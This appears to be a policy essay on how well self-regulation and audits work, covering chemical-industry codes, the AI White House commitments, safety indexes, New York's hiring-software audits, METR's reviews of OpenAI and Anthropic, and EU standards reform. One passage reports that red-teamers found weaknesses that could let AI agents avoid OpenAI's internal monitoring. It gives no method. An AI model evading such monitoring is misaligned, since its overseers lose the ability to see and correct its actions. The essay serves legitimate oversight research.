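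According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had since replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. King also mentioned a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That is encouraging, but measuring the effect of the outside checks would require repeating the emissions comparison for the years after they began.

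### Why a programme might seem to do nothing

A weak result can have several causes. Careless companies may join to look careful, which economists call adverse selection. Companies may also join and then do only the paperwork, a form of moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats these as separate problems. A third possibility is that the programme works but researchers are measuring the wrong thing.

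Adverse selection can make a good programme look bad. Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 80, while non-members go from 50 to 45. The members still pollute much more, even though they cut emissions by 20% and the non-members by only 10%. King and Lenox avoided this problem by measuring improvement as well as emissions.

Adverse selection can explain why members were dirtier, but not why they improved more slowly, since dirty companies in the data generally improved faster than clean ones. The paperwork explanation fits better, because the codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut.

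The measure could also be misleading. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. Responsible Care also covered worker safety and emergency planning, and members may have improved more in those areas.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Researchers who study AI developers have nothing like the emissions reports, so they usually score what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models.

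A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple came last with four. The table shows the commitment with the highest average and the two that Wang and colleagues single out as low. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

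| Commitment | Average score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-made audio and images | 92% | Inflated, because companies that make no such models could get full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Probably informative, because a company has to advertise a reward for it to work |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, but some of the signatories develop few models, and others may keep their security secret |

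A company that guards its weights closely but never discusses its security would score zero on weight security, while a company that publishes a detailed security policy its engineers ignore could get full marks.

Public documents are better evidence when the promise was to publish something. If a company promised a report on a model's limitations and no such report is public, it has broken the promise. Documents can also show that a company has weakened an earlier commitment, but not whether its staff ran a test properly or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

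Some of the promises were also too vague to score accurately. Every signatory committed to "protecting children", for instance. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though they thought the encryption on its platforms prevented detection of child exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the worse performers were more likely to join. The forum's guidance may have helped, but its members also include the largest developers, which can afford staff to write and publish reports. The commitments also suited these developers better than they suited a company like Salesforce, which mainly sells business software.

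The study's biggest limitation is that it scored only companies that had signed, and it has no scores for them from before July 2023. Many of these companies would probably have tested their models and published research anyway, so a score of 53% can't show how much of that work was due to the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they did to meet each commitment, partly to make clear what they changed.

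### Grades for companies' safety frameworks

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can easily check whether they did, but it is harder to judge whether the frameworks are any good. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary survey of the companies.

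Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

The panel's grades for safety practices don't closely follow which commitments companies signed. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code of Practice but came last. Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and in July the European Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind the code.

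The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The finding about the pledges is more solid than the grades because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and favour transparency, so a company that did the same work as Anthropic but published less of it would probably get a lower grade. The scores also don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

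### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is compulsory, but it works partly like a voluntary scheme because employers have so much say over whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring software have had to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

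The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law by not posting an audit, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer needs an audit if a recruiter gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, but may not need one if the recruiter gives something else slightly more weight. Two employers could therefore use the same product and have different duties, and an applicant couldn't tell which of them needed an audit.

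An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, or might have posted its audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because of it, researchers can't tell how many employers broke the law, only how many showed that they complied.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths guideline's benchmark. This may be due more to which employers published than to the software. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Suppose 60 employers get good audit results and 40 get bad ones. If 15 employers with good results publish but only one with bad results does, 94% of the published audits will be good.

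The number of audits grew slowly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 public reports by November 2024, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

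The agency responsible for the law had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The students had much the same problem. The 17 cases were only potential violations, but they show that an agency can report few violations because it isn't looking hard enough. DCI Consulting reports that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

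The law may also have changed conduct in ways that don't show up in a count of audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the software, even though the city hadn't taken action against anyone. Applicants aren't necessarily better off, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

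### Would an ISO certificate do better?

None of these studies covers certification to ISO/IEC 42001. To find out whether certification makes companies safer, researchers would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, using a measure other than the paperwork the standard requires. An announcement like AWS's, that an auditor found no problems, provides neither the comparison nor the measure.

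Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones could easily mislead. Careful companies may be the first to seek a certificate because they have the least to change, in which case certified companies would look safer even if certification did nothing. Companies with a bad reputation may also want one, as the dirtier chemical companies wanted Responsible Care, and their presence among the certified could make a useful certificate look worthless.

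Random assignment would solve this problem, as it did in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Suppose 200 companies that sell hiring software want the certificate. Researchers could choose 100 of them by lottery, pay for their certification this year, and have the rest wait until next year. Meanwhile, outside testers could run the same job applications through all 200 products and count the errors. If the certified companies' products were no better, buyers would have little reason to treat the certificate as a sign of a safer product.

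### What outsiders saw inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 two developers gave outsiders access to information that companies normally keep private. For three weeks in July and August, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring.

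A researcher scoring OpenAI's public documents could have correctly given the company a point for having a monitoring system. Assessing how much of the agents' work the system covered, and whether an agent could get around it, required inside access. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this. OpenAI was already changing the system during the exercise, so some of the improvements may not be due to METR.

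METR could compare Anthropic's conduct with a rule it had written for itself, the research threshold tied to a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators, which means that one year brings almost as much progress as two years used to. The public wording may have been literally accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close Anthropic was to its own limit.

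In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models. Even so, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already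 crossed its threshold, according to a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an actual one. This basis also let Anthropic say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement, but so may securities law, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a filing.

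The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work but got free use of Anthropic's models.

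METR had less access for an earlier review of another part of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is also a good sign of independence. But such reviews need the company's consent, and a company that expected a bad result could refuse.

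Anthropic's rule did change what the public learned. Because Anthropic had written down a threshold and promised regular risk reports, METR could dispute a specific claim. Without the threshold, people outside the company would have had little reason to care whether the figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

It is much less clear that the rule changed how Anthropic builds its models, because crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop. The pause on new releases came less than three weeks after Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, and the announcement may have made the pause easier to justify.

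## Which reforms would change the authors' incentives?

A developer can refuse an outside review, a company can pick a lenient certifier, and a consultant on JTC 21 can choose not to say whom they represent. Reformers want to remove some of these choices. Most of their proposals concern Europe, where a committee's text can gain legal effect.

### Naming employers and clients

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups. In the Commission's summary for the Ombudsman, the organisation demanded that JTC 21 should publish each expert's affiliation, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and better balance the interests on the committee. The Commission's public register of expert groups already lists members and includes agendas and minutes. For consultants, the EU's Transparency Register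 may be a closer model, because lobbying firms that register must list their clients.

Disclosure would make it less useful for a company to place employees in several national delegations, because the chair could see that they were colleagues. The company could still pay people to do the drafting, which may matter more.

The main drawback of disclosure is that some companies might withdraw their experts. Publishing employers' names seems unlikely to cause this, since industry holds a majority on the French, British and Dutch national committees even though outsiders can find out who sits on them. Consultants have more reason to object, because a client may have hired one to avoid speaking under its own name.

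Publishing drafts, unlike publishing names, raises a copyright problem, because experts assign the right to exploit their contributions to CEN-CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the finished standards. Confidentiality also makes it easier to compromise during negotiations, but releasing the minutes after the Commission cites a standard would preserve most of that benefit and still let researchers find out who asked for which change.

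The law is unsettled because, as the European Ombudsman pointed out, the Court of Justice has ruled only on finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's request for documents didn't lead to a ruling because the group never asked the Commission to review the refusal, the usual step before going to court.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal would make standards organisations publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. The list would provide an official count, replacing searches of LinkedIn. But a consultant's client would stay hidden if the consultant could be listed under the consultancy's name alone.

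### Letting the Commission preside over the drafting

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose a "twin track" plan that would take some of the drafting away from the standards bodies. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI would remain in charge of standards that mainly help products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the others, including those for products that bring a provider into direct conflict with the people affected and those where protecting such people is politically contentious.

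Some of JTC 21's drafts would be easy to sort. A standard that classifies computer vision tasks belongs with the standards bodies, and one on bias belongs with the Commission. Risk management is harder because the same standard has to cover both physical injuries and loan applicants whom a bank wrongly rejects. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on the criteria and the procedure. Until somebody does that work, companies would have good reason to lobby over whether a standard goes to the standards bodies or the Commission.

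The Commission would write its texts as common specifications, which the AI Act already provides for. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 lets the Commission use them if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. A provider that follows them gets the presumption of conformity. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, in which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats, and representatives of the member states vote on the text.

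The European Commission's power to replace a weak standard with common specifications could change how a committee behaves, even if the Commission never uses it. Companies gain less by weakening a standard if they expect the Commission to replace it. But they have to believe the threat, and in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the Act. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment.

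It isn't clear that officials could do the job. The Commission's staff have reviewed JTC 21's drafts, but reviewing a draft is easier than writing one. An official may notice that a draft lets speech recognition providers choose their own bias test, but not know how to design a better one. The Commission would probably have to ask some of JTC 21's experts for help, including those from companies.

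The closest precedent is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It took far less time to write than EN 18286, which suggests that a Commission-led process can be quick, but model developers had better access to its drafters than civil society groups did. Yeung and Shaw also want the drafting to be open and participatory. Judging by the Code, this matters more than who leads the process.

Other critics would rather repair the existing system. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) accepts many of the complaints about how Europe makes standards but argues that engineers can learn from standards what fundamental rights require of an AI system. This requires drafters to understand those rights. Ho-Dac, a law professor, was a volunteer on the French AI committee when she wrote this. She also describes the opposite view,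 that fundamental rights are a matter for the EU's political institutions and do not belong in a technical standard.

The consumer organisation ANEC suggests a division of labour that could satisfy both sides. It wants standardisation to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions", and asks the Commission for clearer requests. For example, the Commission could state in a request that a bank may not offset harm to applicants against its own savings, and leave JTC 21 to work out how to test for the harm. This needs far fewer officials than writing whole standards, and would give critics a more specific baseline for judging whether a committee had moved away from the public interest. However, the Commission would have to make the choices that legislators avoided when they wrote "acceptable" into the AI Act.

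ANEC also wants a permanent, multidisciplinary team inside the Commission to check whether standards fit EU law, replacing the outside consultants who do this now. This would extend the Commission's in-house review of the AI Act standards to other laws, and consultancies with people on drafting committees would no longer assess standards.

### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

The EU's main law on standardisation dates from 2012. The Commission proposed a replacement on 6 October 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. The Commission mainly wants to speed up standard-setting. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standards, notes that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers in the single market.

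*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards bodies, with common specifications as a targeted fallback. Companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while the full standard was in progress. The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese* (Bonini, 2026) reports expected savings of €300 million a year.

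EN 18286 was late, but it took less time than the new target. So the AI Act's problem was more that legislators set a date the system could hardly have met than that JTC 21 was unusually slow. Faster procedures could also help the companies that already have the most influence. If a provider can rely on an interim document, whoever writes the first draft gains an advantage before outsiders have commented on the finished text. ANEC warned before the proposal came out that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

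Another change would let the Commission send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers this possibly the most important part of the proposal, because bodies without official European status already write many of the leading software standards. It would also weaken the bargaining position of CEN and CENELEC, which can now turn down a request knowing the Commission has few alternatives. The danger is that the work could move to a consortium where companies vote directly, which they can't do in JTC 21. The effect would depend largely on the conditions the Commission set for the new organisations.

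The proposal would also create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free. A charity would no longer have to file a request to read a cited AI standard. Standards bodies would lose some income from selling texts, and so would have less reason to issue frequent revisions. They might then depend more on other income, which for a body like BSI includes certification. Free access also makes it harder to reuse international standards, which ISO and IEC sell. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists this among the difficulties that led to the revision.

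OpenForum Europe welcomes the proposal, which would make it easier for open-source developers to take part. Before it appeared, *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), by the German industry federation BDI, asked the Commission to keep the current framework's strengths and fix only the parts with clear weaknesses. ANEC, which represents consumers, also wanted targeted amendments rather than an overhaul, so this isn't simply a dispute between industry and consumers. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants the Commission to keep common specifications as a last resort. It points out that Omnibus IV, a separate package of product rules, contains a different procedure for them, which could leave companies with two sets of rules for the same tool.

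The new law will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards, which JTC 21 is supposed to finish by the end of 2026. The duty to list participants could still apply to later editions, in which the committee may address comments it postponed.

### Paying more people to take part

The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), an article sponsored by one of those associations, SMEunited, warns that the text could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Small firms also want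 a say in standards unrelated to legislation, because they use them to compete and to sell to larger companies.

Funding seems to increase participation. EU grants to the four official consumer, worker, environmental and small-business organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and the European Commission reports that their part in technical discussions grew too. New legislation also created more work for them over that period, so the grants may not explain all of the increase. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations still had trouble with the length of the process, how standards bodies are run, and uneven participation at national level.

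Grants to European organisations don't give them a vote, because only national bodies vote on a standard. Money might therefore achieve more in the national mirror committees, which decide how each country votes. Of the EEA countries, 29 have a vote in CEN (all except Liechtenstein). If a full-time expert costs €120,000 a year including travel, a half-time civil society expert for each of them would cost 29 × €60,000 = €1.74 million a year. That is less than five times ETUC's present grant for all its standards work, and under 1% of the savings the Commission expects from the new law.

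A committee as large as the British one could still easily outvote one expert. A national body could reserve a share of seats for people whom AI systems affect, or require the committee to answer their objections in writing. The second option costs less and leaves a record. Public funding also has a drawback, because an organisation that depends on Commission grants may hesitate to criticise the Commission.

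### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

False reports of compliance fell sharply in the Gujarat experiment, where clients no longer chose or paid their auditors. A similar scheme for AI could charge every company seeking a certificate the same fee, assign certifiers by lottery from those qualified for the industry, and send a second team to repeat a sample of the work. Fully repeating one audit in five would raise the total cost by about a fifth.

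Certifiers that are good at selling would lose their advantage, and clients could no longer shop around on price, so both would probably object. Clients can also leave if the certificate is voluntary, so such a scheme has the best chance where the law requires an outside audit.

The AI Act requires an outside assessment for some biometric systems. Under Article 43, the provider can normally choose any notified body, meaning an assessor that a government has authorised. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment. EU legislators have therefore accepted that a provider shouldn't always choose its own assessor. Randomly assigning assessors to the other biometric systems would be a small change to the law, and it would let researchers test the idea on AI for the first time.

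### Licensing private verifiers

Another approach keeps competition between private assessors but makes them answer to the state. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, describes a system in which a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to find ways of achieving it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield, a law professor, also advised OpenAI. The fact that people close to a leading developer helped invent a system that lets developers choose their own regulator is a reason to examine the incentives carefully, but it doesn't make the idea a bad one.

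California's SB 813 is a much weaker version, because companies don't have to hire a verifier and the state doesn't set a maximum level of harm. The non-profit Fathom backed the bill in 2025, when the bill would have given certified developers some legal protection against injury claims. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

This change may have improved the incentives. If a certificate blocked lawsuits, a developer would want the verifier that granted one most easily. When a jury can weigh the audit, the injured person's lawyer can attack it as superficial, so a developer that expects to go to court has a reason to pay for a rigorous one. A developer that only wants a badge for its website has no such reason, and verifiers may serve both kinds of client.

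A licence also gives the verifier something to lose. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $500,000 a year from its licence and could make another $20,000 by passing a client that should fail. If being caught would cost it a year's profit, leniency loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 4%. That threshold is low, but to reach it the agency has to repeat enough audits and be able to tell a lenient verdict from an honest disagreement. It must also be willing to punish. If only three organisations can assess frontier models, closing one would leave developers with a long queue, so the agency will be reluctant to do it, and the verifiers will know that.

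SB 813 hasn't taken effect, so nobody yet knows which kind of verifier will attract more clients. Independent assignment and payment of auditors is the only one of these reforms that has been tested in a randomised trial.

| Reform | Author it mainly affects | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing experts' employers and consultants' clients | Companies and consultancies on JTC 21 | Weak: companies still join national committees whose members are known, but nobody has measured an effect on the texts |
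| Clearer requests from the Commission | JTC 21's drafters | Argument only |
| Drafting led by the Commission | Standards bodies and the companies active in them | Mixed: the Code of Practice was quicker, but developers had better access than other participants |
| Permanent assessment team in the Commission | Consultancies that assess standards | Weak: officials found serious problems in the AI drafts, but nobody compared them with consultants |
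| Free access to standards developed under EU law | Standards bodies that sell texts | Argument only, as far as drafting is concerned |
| Paid participation | Civil society and small firms | Weak: participation grew along with funding, but the effect on the texts is unknown |
| Auditors assigned at random and paid from a pool | Certifiers | Strong for pollution audits, untested for AI |
| Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers and the developers that hire them | None yet: California's law has not taken effect |
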